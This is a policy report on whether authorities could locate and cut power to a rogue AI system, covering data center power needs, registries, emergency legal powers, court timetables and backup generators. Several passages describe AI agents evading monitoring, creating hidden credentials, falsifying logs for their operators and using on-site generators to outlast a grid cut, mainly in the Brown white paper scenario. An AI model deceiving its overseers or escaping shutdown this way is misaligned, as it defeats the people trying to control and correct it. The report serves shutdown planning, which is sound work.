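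| Activity | Power, with overheads unless noted | Compared with a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, 2025 | Over 100 MW | The whole site |
| OpenAI's entire fleet, end of 2025 | About 1,900 MW before cooling | 19 sites or more |
| Chatbot for ten million light users | 2.5 MW on average | One fortieth |
| One rack of 72 chips | About 196 kW | One 500th |
| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | About 22 to 196 kW | One 4,600th to one 500th |

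Training the most capable models needs hundreds of megawatts, or soon will, and so does serving agents to millions of people. Running even a few hundred copies of a finished model does not. The roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI lost track of in July 2026 would together have drawn less than 18 MW before cooling, even if each had occupied its own eight-chip server. That is a high estimate, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once.

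The first premise is therefore much stronger for training a dangerous system than for running one. A rogue system would again need the larger amounts of power to train a more capable successor, but not to keep itself running.

### Spreading a training run over many sites

Even training does not have to happen in one place. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, which has also sketched a hypothetical run of more than 10 gigawatts over sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fiber. The design is meant to get around the limits of any single power supply, but somebody trying to avoid attention could use the same technique.

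Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to use a few very large data centers as long as nobody restricts them. They think that if governments agreed to ban large training runs, a cheating state would probably split its run between sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. At 196 kW a rack, each site would draw about 14 MW and be about as conspicuous as a medium-sized factory. Seven or eight such sites could match the largest known training run of 2025.

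### Finding the buildings

A site of 100 MW or more is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling units, a substation, and a row of diesel generators on satellite pictures, according to the group's *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county, found large buildings on freshly cleared land, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

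A data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and size. The researchers also calculate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document. The method can also produce large errors. Their first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1,500 MW, far too much for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

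Outsiders can estimate a site's power needs without the host country's cooperation. Epoch AI, for example, lowered its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170 MW in November 2026, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Public tracking of AI data centers is incomplete. Epoch AI's database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2026, which the group estimates is 46 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database is more likely to miss data centers below 100 MW, which together can hold a lot of computing capacity. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling equipment, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A government with legal powers could do better than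 a research group working from public sources, but it would have to start requesting information before the emergency.

Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu, a company that photographs heat from orbit, has published an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that it says shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mining chips and AI chips both turn their power into heat, so a thermal image can't distinguish between them.

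A utility usually learns about a new site before there is anything to photograph, because the developer has to ask for a connection. Developers also tend to announce their plans. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced campuses of over 100 MW since early 2021, some of which may never open. The developers behind the largest 2025 proposals intend to build and run their own power supply off the grid. If a site never applies for a connection, the utility has no application on file and cannot cut the site's power. Epoch AI expects almost all such sites to join the grid eventually, and gas turbines need air-quality permits, so these sites are still fairly easy to find.

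### What the registers record

A list of large electricity customers would be quicker to use than satellite pictures, and PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, wants to make one. PJM runs the grid in 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), filed with federal energy regulators on August 13, would create a Large Load Registry of all customers with a combined peak demand of 50 MW or more. The registry would list each customer's size, location and starting date, and any backup generation and its fuel. States, utilities and regulators could see it, subject to confidentiality rules.

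In July the board described a registry of new customers only, according to Aton (2026), *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. The August proposal also covers existing customers, which matters because the largest AI systems already run at existing sites.

PJM wants the registry for power shortages, when it would tell utilities to reduce the demand of certain new large customers before any households lose power. To do that, it needs to know how many megawatts it can shed and where. An authority planning an emergency shutdown could also use the registry to learn in advance which sites are large, where they are and whether they have generators.

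The registry would not show what runs at a site. PJM's description has no field for a building's tenants, chip types or models, so the entry for a 60 MW bitcoin mine could look much like the entry for a 60 MW AI site. The threshold is also high for anyone looking for a single system. A site just under 50 MW has room for about 250 racks, which could run 250 copies of a model that fills a rack or more than 2,000 copies of one that needs eight chips.

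The European Union's threshold is a hundred times lower. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year, and four GB200 racks are enough to reach that. Operators report information such as floor area, energy and water use, and reuse of waste heat. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU designed the requirement to measure efficiency, so operators do not have to report which models run at a site, and a yearly report would be of little use for finding a newly installed system.

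Either register could record tenants and chips if regulators asked for them. Recording models would be harder, because a customer can swap models in minutes without the electricity company being able to tell.

### From a system to a meter

Even if people know which AI system is doing harm, they still have to find out where it is running before they can cut its power. The developer's address is little help, because cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI.

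In the simplest arrangement, a developer leases all or a large part of a site. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Colossus 2 had three users in August 2026: SpaceXAI, Anthropic, and Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. Cutting power to the whole site to stop one company's model would also have stopped the other two companies' work. These contracts are often secret, so outsiders may know a building in great detail without knowing whose models run in it.

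Most cloud customers rent computers by the hour, and the provider's software decides which machines they get. A customer usually chooses a region, meaning a group of data centers around a city, without learning which building does the work. The provider's systems keep track of every job, so an authority could find the machine by asking the provider, but the utility could not find it from its own records.

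Popular models run in many places at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models from their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and that outside clouds accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025. It adds that the developer may not control these machines, so OpenAI or Anthropic might be unable to list every place its model is running, or to shut them all down. Software also moves work between sites, as when it sent requests from Ashburn to Chicago in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

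Agents are harder to find and shut off because they combine AI chips with ordinary computing. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes them as long workflows in which conventional cloud machines coordinate many calls to a model, along with storage, databases and other tools. The program that stores an agent's task and passwords may run on an ordinary server in one city, while the model runs on a rack in another. If the rack loses power, the program can send its next request to a different provider. If the ordinary server loses power, the agent stops unless it has a copy somewhere else. But nobody looking for an AI system would look at that server first, and its few hundred watts would not stand out on any meter.

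Axios makes a similar point, that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug to pull. This is true of a service or a group of agents, but a single copy of a model can be shut off by unplugging one rack, though it is hard to know which one.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine whether US authorities could cut the power quickly. They list failure to locate the agent as one of five ways an order could fail, and they expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. The arithmetic above supports this. A single site that could train a leading model today needs about 100 MW, while a site that could run one needs a rack and an adequate power supply, which thousands of ordinary data centers have.

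In their main scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data center, where the owner rents space, power and cooling to many companies. The developer has no control over the adapted model or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm falsified logs. The firm does not know anything is wrong, the developer does not know where the model is running, and the utility sees only one large customer, the landlord.

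The landlord is better placed than any of them. Colocation companies commonly measure each tenant's power use for billing, and they can switch off one tenant's circuits without affecting the others. If investigators could trace the attacks to the firm's account, the landlord could lead them to the right row of racks. They would need internet addresses and billing records to do that, and an agent that routes its traffic through other people's computers would slow them down.

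Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and note that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. A search that takes a week is fast enough for a system tied to one rented rack, but if the system moves every day, the search would only find places it has already left.

### What the power draw gives away

Different kinds of computing use power in different patterns. If investigators could recognize AI training from the pattern on the utility's meter, or notice a model that should not be there, they would not have to trust the operator's records.

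Scher and Thiergart considered whether power measurements could help check that countries keep an agreement not to run large training jobs. They consider it "likely difficult" to classify what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption, because they assume a well-funded government is trying to hide the work. But they suggest that inspectors with temporary access to a site's code could run known jobs, record the power each one draws, and use those recordings to recognize the same jobs later. Their feasibility estimates are rough, and they describe the field as young.

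Synchronized training is the easiest kind of AI work to recognize, because its swings in power demand would show up on a meter that takes many readings a second. These swings strain the grid, so operators already have a reason to smooth them with batteries, which also makes training harder to recognize. An operator who wanted to hide training could also run other jobs at the same time or keep the chips busy with useless calculations between steps.

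Heat and network traffic are further clues. BlueDot Impact's *Are you secretly training AI?*, an exploratory project, suggests that a developer might mask any one of these signals but would struggle to mask them all. That sounds plausible for a large training run, which needs a lot of power, cooling and networking.

A slower meter can still show the most computing that could have taken place. Suppose an operator declares jobs that should have used 1,600 megawatt-hours in a day, and the meter shows 2,000. The operator would have to explain the other 400, which is enough to run about 85 racks all day. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for chips, in which a data center accounts for what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Both methods get weaker if the operator can overstate how much the declared jobs needed.

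A site's electricity meter is almost useless for detecting a single running copy. A rack with its overheads uses 0.2 percent of a 100 MW site's power, which is about the margin of error of a good utility meter. Ordinary variation in the site's power use is far larger, since Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. A rogue copy might not even add to the total, because it could take over chips that were already busy with other work. The meter might have exposed a secret training run in the Brown scenario, but it would not have revealed one agent on a few rented servers.

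For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and later check that they are still where their owners declared them to be. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also say that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers, but they consider chips that can securely report their own location far from ready. Someone who stole the secret key stored in such a chip could make it appear to be somewhere else.

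A list of the chips in each building would include the 14 MW sites that PJM's registry would miss, and it would distinguish AI sites from bitcoin mines. Finding the rack that runs a particular model would still require the records of whoever rents out the chips.

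## Who may order a power cut, and how long it takes

Once investigators know which machines to stop, they need someone with the authority to stop them. A breaker opens almost instantly, so the speed of a power cut depends mostly on how long a valid order takes to reach the person at the controls.

Colgan and colleagues argue that if the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. American utilities disconnect customers every day for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, and they black out whole districts in a severe shortage. But the rules that allow this don't cover a customer who pays on time and has safe wiring, even if its computers are running a program that nobody controls.

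### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six escalating steps. Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | The developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
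| Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center landlord | Many private companies have to act, and one missed route keeps it online |
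| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system can use computers abroad |

AI agents have shown signs of getting past the first two steps. In tests, some seem able to evade monitoring, and some have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

Colgan and colleagues see four ways people could end up needing the last step. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is running by itself. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

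These failures are likely to happen together. If each of the first five steps failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases, and preparing the sixth step would hardly be worth the effort. But a system that can falsify its own logs can more easily defeat the other steps too, because nobody revokes the passwords of a system that seems to be behaving. Colgan and colleagues describe the simultaneous failure of every safeguard as what an adversarial system would try to arrange.

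People also don't have to take these steps one at a time. A utility could send a crew to the substation while the developer is still revoking passwords, and call the crew back if revoking them works. This would save hours, but somebody would have to warn the utility while the evidence was still weak, and a company that suspects its own product has commercial reasons to wait.

### A rogue agent on rented machines

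Colgan and colleagues test the ladder on a moderately dangerous system. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The law matters more when the danger is serious but not so extreme that everyone would forgive an illegal order.

In one example, a hacking agent runs on rented machines, and its falsified logs deceive the firm that operates it. The firm could switch the agent off but sees no reason to. The developer's license covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to shut the agent down. The agent has created new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list, so revoking the known ones leaves others working. It disguises its victims' payments as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it.

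That leaves the landlord, who controls the firm's circuits. Suppose an investigator phones to say that the firm's program has broken into hospitals, and the firm checks its logs and denies it. Hosting contracts commonly let a provider suspend a customer who attacks others, so the landlord may already have the right to act. But the landlord risks a lawsuit if the investigator is wrong or the caller isn't an investigator, so a cautious landlord would ask for a court order.

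Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". A grid cut matters only if the landlord refuses a judge's order to switch off the racks, can't be reached or has been hacked. In those cases, nobody on the site will help to stop the generators. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

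Disconnecting the building from the internet would avoid the problem of backup generators, but Colgan and colleagues consider the existing legal powers to compel a disconnection ill-suited, untested or both. For example, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over wire communications during a war or threat of war. A hacking program running in a rented rack does not fit that condition well.

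### Cutting off data centers in a power shortage

American grid authorities have rules for reducing the demand of large data centers and have been adding to them quickly. They wrote these rules to handle electricity shortages.

Texas has one of the strongest laws on cutting power to large users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting customers of 75 MW or more during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers*. In an energy emergency, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, may give reasonable notice and have the local utility tell these customers to start their backup generators or reduce their demand. Sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it is shedding load. ERCOT can separately pay large customers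 to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

PJM wanted a similar power. Its plan of August 13, 2026 covered new customers of 50 MW or more that did not bring enough generation of their own. PJM would have warned utilities when reserves tightened and then ordered the cuts at the lowest of three emergency alert levels. The states and utilities would have chosen the sites.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected that plan on October 9 but approved the registry of large customers. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Most data centers are retail customers, meaning they buy electricity for their own use, and US states regulate retail sales. FERC objected that some provisions "appear to dictate which retail customers taking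 retail service will be curtailed" (T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*).

Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that the decision prevents PJM from singling out big new customers to lose power before homes, hospitals or schools. David Rosner, one of the commissioners, said that data centers without critical functions should lose power first, but that state regulators have to make that rule.

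A federal order to disconnect one AI site would raise the same division-of-powers problem. FERC would not let PJM decide which retail customers lose power even to protect households from blackouts, and a regulator trying to stop a computer program would have a weaker connection to electricity policy. The ruling does not limit the president or the courts, whose powers come from other laws, but the bodies that know the grid best can't simply write an AI rule into their own procedures.

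The Energy Department has used emergency powers to get generators running. During a heatwave in July 2026, it told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioners (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). T&D World describes another order, in force from October 13 to 16, when warm weather coincided with power plant maintenance. The order authorized PJM to direct the use of backup generation as a last resort before declaring the highest alert level. The department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused across the country.

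| Rule | Trigger | Which sites | Notice | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Energy emergency | 75 MW or more | Reasonable notice | ERCOT, through the utility | Law since June 2025 |
| PJM's interim service | Reserves tightening | New sites of 50 MW or more without enough new supply | A warning to utilities first | PJM, through utilities | Rejected October 9, 2026 |
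| PJM's use of backup generation | Supply almost exhausted | Sites with backup generators | 15 minutes in PJM's manual | PJM | Energy Department order in force October 13–16, 2026 |

Under every rule in the table, a data center can comply by switching to its own generators and continuing to compute. This fully meets a grid operator's goal, because it frees the site's megawatts for other customers, but it doesn't help an official who is trying to stop an AI system.

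The rules would still help in an AI emergency because they give the grid operator a list of large sites, a telephone number for each utility and some practice in using both. In Texas they also put a working switch at each new site. Sending a crew to disable the generators would be a separate job with its own legal basis.

### Powers that might stretch

To use existing electricity law against a rogue AI system, the U.S. government would probably start with Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the basis for the Energy Department's orders. It allows the energy secretary to order temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery and transmission of electricity the secretary judges will best meet an emergency. A government lawyer could argue that this includes ordering a utility to stop delivering power to a particular site. The data center's lawyer would reply that Congress gave the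 secretary a power to keep electricity flowing. Both arguments are reasonable, and a utility that received such an order would have to guess which one a judge would accept.

Congress added a more suitable power in 2015. Under Section 215A of the same act, the president can declare a grid security emergency in writing, and the energy secretary can then order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. Such emergencies include malicious electronic attacks on the equipment that keeps the grid running. The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities, so its actions might qualify if they threatened the utilities' control systems. Theft from hospitals alone would not qualify. Judges might also have to decide whether an attack can be malicious when no human intended it.

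Grid operators can act faster than either of these laws allows if a site endangers the grid itself. Under North American Electric Reliability Corporation standards, a utility must follow an operator's instruction unless that would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. If a data center's demand swung sharply enough to threaten its neighbors' power supply, the operator could order it disconnected within minutes and explain afterwards. But an AI agent hacking from one rack barely affects the site's demand, so the operator would have no legitimate reason to give that instruction.

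A governor can declare an emergency, and a state utility commission can give orders to the utilities it regulates. These officials don't face the limits on FERC's authority over retail customers. But they would be applying laws written for storms, floods and unsafe equipment, and cutting power to an AI service spread over five states would require all five states to agree.

### Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency miners

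Kazakhstan has already cut electricity to a whole class of computing sites. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, miners moved their machines to Kazakhstan, which soon had the second-largest share of the world's Bitcoin computing. When the grid could not meet demand, the national grid company, KEGOC, cut off the registered miners for the last week of January 2022.

The order worked quickly for several reasons. The state controls KEGOC, so nobody had to persuade a private utility. The miners had registered, and the company knew their grid connections. The computing stopped when the power went off because the miners had little reason to own backup generators. A mine can stop at any moment without losing work, and diesel power usually costs more than the coins are worth.

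Unregistered miners were much harder to deal with. The energy ministry had estimated that registered mines used about 600 MW and that unregistered ones might use twice as much. After the January cut, inspectors and criminal investigators spent weeks finding the unregistered mines, even though these were noisy, hot buildings full of machines. By mid-March, the authorities reported that 106 illegal operations had stopped, about half of them voluntarily.

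Kazakhstan's miners were also passive targets. Many of them sent their machines abroad when the electricity became unreliable, which took trucks and customs papers, whereas an AI model can be moved as a file. The Kazakh case is therefore good evidence that a state can idle hundreds of megawatts of registered computing within a day or so, but little evidence of whether a power cut would stop a system that can run elsewhere.

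### Bills for an AI kill switch

Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors include Representative Ted Lieu of California, relies on technical measures by the AI company and not on a physical switch, according to the German broadcaster DW. It does not involve the power grid. On the Brown ladder, the bill strengthens the steps that belong to the developer. As of September 2026, it had not become law.

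A duty to build shutdown tools would have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were running inside the company's own tests. It would help less with the agent on rented machines, because that agent's developer can't reach the hardware. Lawmakers could extend the duty to the firm that adapts a model, but that firm believes the falsified logs, so it would see no reason to use the tools.

The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attacks the bill as a response to science fiction. Its example is an AI system that has disabled air traffic control across the country, is working to take out the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. Whether or not this is likely, it exposes a weakness of the bill, because the changed passwords would also lock the controllers out of a software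 switch, but not out of an electrical breaker.

Companies are also trying to remove the delay on their side. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with no human decision involved. These would be faster than anything a utility could do, but they would depend on an AI monitor's judgment, and a monitor that can shut down a commercial service by itself will sometimes do so by mistake.

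Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism is fair for the case they study. If Congress gave a named official the power to order a shutdown, the official would still need to know which building to call, how the person answering could verify the order, and who would turn off the generators.

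### Three timetables

People can cut a site's power by agreement, under an emergency order or through a court. The times below are rough estimates unless they come from a real case. They start once investigators have found the right machines.

| Stage | By agreement | By emergency order | Through a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Weeks or months, but before the crisis | Little for a power shortage; for AI, lawyers first have to find a law that fits | Hours or days to gather evidence and write the papers |
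| Getting the order | Minutes to check that the call is genuine | About a day for a shortage; unknown for AI | The same day at best; weeks if the company resists |
| Carrying it out | Seconds remotely, hours if a crew has to drive | The same | The same, perhaps with US marshals present |
| Likely total after the decision | Minutes to a few hours | Unknown | One day to several weeks |

**Agreement** is the fastest route because the parties settle the terms in advance. The customer signs a contract specifying when its supply may stop, in return for an earlier connection or a lower price. FERC has encouraged such contracts for data centers that share a site with a power plant. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), the commission confirmed in June that PJM must offer new services to customers willing and able to limit what they take from the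 grid. The contract services require a protection scheme that holds the site to its limit, according to Mondaq's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads*.

PJM filed the latest version of its plan for large loads on November 16. The plan includes a non-firm service, whose customers accept that their supply can be interrupted. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM wants the service to start on March 16, 2027. The other five regional grid operators under FERC's orders have also filed plans. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary from December, finds that the plans differ by region on curtailment and that retail service remains a matter for the states.

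FERC objected to PJM's August plan because it imposed a cut on retail customers. Customers who choose interruptible service have agreed to be cut off, so contracts look like the more promising way to obtain a fast AI cutoff. But existing contracts deal with the state of the grid. A site could refuse to disconnect over a rogue agent unless its contract listed that as grounds for disconnection, and an AI company has little reason to agree to such a clause if its competitors don't have to.

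An emergency order can be quick when officials have issued many like it. PJM sent out its alert on Monday, October 12, and the Energy Department's order took effect the next day. The department had the legal basis, wording and recipient ready because it had done the same thing in July. None of this would be ready for the first order against an AI system. Lawyers in several departments would have to agree on a statute, a senior official would have to sign, and the utility's lawyers would want to read the order before the utility cut the power. A frightened enough official might get all this done in an afternoon, and the utility might comply out of the same fear, but planners can't count on either.

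**A court** can also act within a day. A federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the order can last up to 14 days before a hearing. The government could apply for one, and perhaps a hospital that the agent had robbed could too. The applicant would have to show that the attacks came from these racks, and the firm's falsified logs would be evidence to the contrary.

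Two American cases give an idea of how long this takes. In February 2011, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. On March 16, with a court order and US marshals, its staff entered hosting centers in seven cities and seized the servers that controlled the network. Microsoft spent much of the time in between preparing to seize all the servers at once, so that the operators could not move to others. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the two sides were still arguing 41 days later, when the government dropped the case because it had found another way into the phone.

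A landlord with no stake in the agent would probably behave more like the hosting centers than like Apple. Secrecy would be harder than in 2011, however, because the agent can read whatever reaches the firm's computers. If the court notified the firm by email, the agent could know about the order before the landlord. The applicants would have to deliver the order to the landlord by hand and ask the judge to keep the papers sealed.

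The Brown scenario unfolds over several weeks, so a court order that took three days would still prevent much of the damage if the agent stayed where it was. The judge could also order the landlord to disconnect the batteries and keep the generators off, which a cut at the substation can't do.

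## Backup generators and private power plants

A utility can cut a data center's grid supply at once by opening the breakers at its entrance, but most large sites will keep computing for half a day or more on their own generators. In a short emergency, this defeats the argument's third premise, that nothing on the site can replace the grid supply for long. A growing number of developers are also building power plants that can supply a data center permanently. Opening the utility's breakers may have little effect at those sites, and a few have no utility connection.

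### The first minutes and the first days

When the breakers open, the UPS batteries take over without a gap. In a conventional data center they usually last five to fifteen minutes, much longer than the generators need to take over. Diesel engines start from cold in 10 to 20 seconds, according to *Diesel Generators*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Texas at Arlington. NFPA 110, an American standard for emergency power, allows them a minute to reach full load.

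According to the chapter, about 1 percent of well-maintained backup generators fail to start, compared with more than 5 percent of neglected ones. The 500 MW design by Challa and colleagues has one generator for each of its 200 pods, so a grid cut would black out two pods on average, or ten or more if the owner had neglected the generators. The rest would keep running, as data centers in Virginia did when they dropped off the grid after a fault.

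How long backup generators can run depends on how much fuel is stored. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers by how well they withstand failures, requires at least 12 hours of generator fuel, according to Flexential's *Data center tier comparison*. The National Electrical Code requires 72 hours for critical facilities such as emergency services. Commercial data centers don't have to meet that requirement, but they often store at least that much, according to *Diesel Generators*. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives 96 hours as the upper end.

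Laws that let a grid operator cut off data centers in a power shortage may lead the centers to install backup power that lasts longer. Nathalie Limandibhratha, an analyst at BloombergNEF, says in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* that some business leaders are considering 50 to 100 hours of backup because of the changing rules in Texas.

Backup generators can usually run for longer than their fuel lasts. One international rating for standby engines allows only 200 hours of running a year, a little over eight days. But *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013), a paper from the manufacturer Caterpillar, quotes an Uptime rule that generators at sites in Uptime's two highest classes must have no limit on consecutive running hours. Federal air-quality rules restrict how long operators may run emergency engines for tests, but not how long they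 may run them in a real emergency. Lawyers could dispute whether a deliberate cut by the authorities counts as an emergency, but the engines would keep running during the dispute.

### A tanker an hour

Diesel generators burn 250 to 300 liters per megawatt-hour, and *Diesel Generators* uses 262 in its calculations. A site that draws 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so at that rate its generators would burn about 630,000 liters a day. Three days' supply is 1.9 million liters, which would fill ten of the largest tanks the chapter describes.

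*The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, an article by the fuel supplier Mansfield Energy, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey for northern Virginia, where data centers drew 4,140 MW in 2024. Running them all on generators would take nearly 7 million gallons of diesel a day, or 40 trucks an hour. At that rate, a 100 MW site would need 23 trucks a day, or roughly one an hour, each carrying about 27,600 liters.

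Finding 23 trucks of diesel a day is fairly easy if only one site has lost its supply. After a regional blackout, every data center, hospital and waterworks would want the same trucks, and a storm might have closed the roads. An AI site would therefore get fuel more easily after a targeted cut than after a regional blackout, unless the authorities also stopped the deliveries. They could do that most easily at the site's few entrances, since the tankers could come from any depot.

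High fuel prices wouldn't stop the generators. In April 2026, Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* reported that war in the Middle East had raised American diesel prices by up to 40 percent. At the $2.61 a gallon that *Diesel Generators* assumes, a 100 MW site would spend about $430,000 a day on fuel. Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, which is around $3 million a day for a site of that size.

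The usual figures for hours of storage also assume that the whole site runs at full power. At the 60 to 80 percent of capacity that Epoch AI reports as typical, 72 hours of fuel would last 90 to 120 hours. It would last much longer if the operator, or an AI system in control of the site's software, shut down everything except a few racks. Diesel engines run badly if they are kept below about 30 percent of their rated output for long periods. For a 2.5 MW generator, that minimum is 750 kilowatts, enough for three racks with their cooling. Even allowing for poor efficiency at that load, the 1.9 million liters would run one such engine for about ten months.

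Someone would have to pump fuel to the generator from the other tanks, change its oil and repair it when it broke down. A training run on thousands of chips could not continue this way, but several copies of a finished model could keep running. An authority that cut the grid supply to stop one rogue copy might therefore also have to empty the fuel tanks or enter the building.

### Power plants beside the data center

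Diesel generators are cheap to buy but expensive to run. *Diesel Generators* estimates the full cost of their electricity at $143 to $445 per megawatt-hour. For comparison, *Behind the Label*, a note from the energy research firm Enverus, uses $69 for grid power in Texas. Developers who want to run a site for years without the grid buy other equipment, mostly gas turbines or large gas engines. Some choose fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Developers can also connect to a neighboring nuclear plant, or install solar panels with enough batteries to last through the night and cloudy weather. The industry calls such plants behind-the-meter because they are on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

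In June 2026, the energy-data firm Cleanview counted 59 American data centers that had built or planned their own generation, about 90 gigawatts in total. That was more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the United States, compared with 30 percent in an earlier Cleanview count reported in E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. Only about 2 gigawatts, at four projects, were operating in June, and another 1.1 gigawatts were under construction.

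According to a later Cleanview update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, operating capacity has nearly doubled since June and construction has roughly quadrupled, which would put each at about 4 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders. Orders are better evidence than announcements because money is at stake, but outsiders can't check the count. In the firm's forecast *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

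Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that almost 90 percent of the world's planned on-site gas projects for data centers were in the United States.

Some projects plan to run off the grid. Thomas names the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia and a campus in Millard County, Utah. Microsoft has signed up for 1.35 gigawatts of Monarch's 2-gigawatt first phase. The Utah developer, Joule Capital Partners, has ordered 4 gigawatts of gas engines but had no tenant as of June. Meta's two Socrates plants near Columbus, Ohio, which total 400 megawatts, also have no grid connection. In El Paso, Texas, 813 small gas generators will power another Meta site off the grid for its first five years.

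Many of these sites will probably join the grid later, as Epoch AI expects. Meta's planned off-grid plant at Bowling Green, Ohio, is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. *Behind the Label* predicts that even fully separate sites will work toward a grid connection as they grow, unless new transmission lines arrive so late that the temporary plant becomes permanent. BloombergNEF warns in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) that developers may have good economic reasons to keep running their gas plants even after connecting to the grid.

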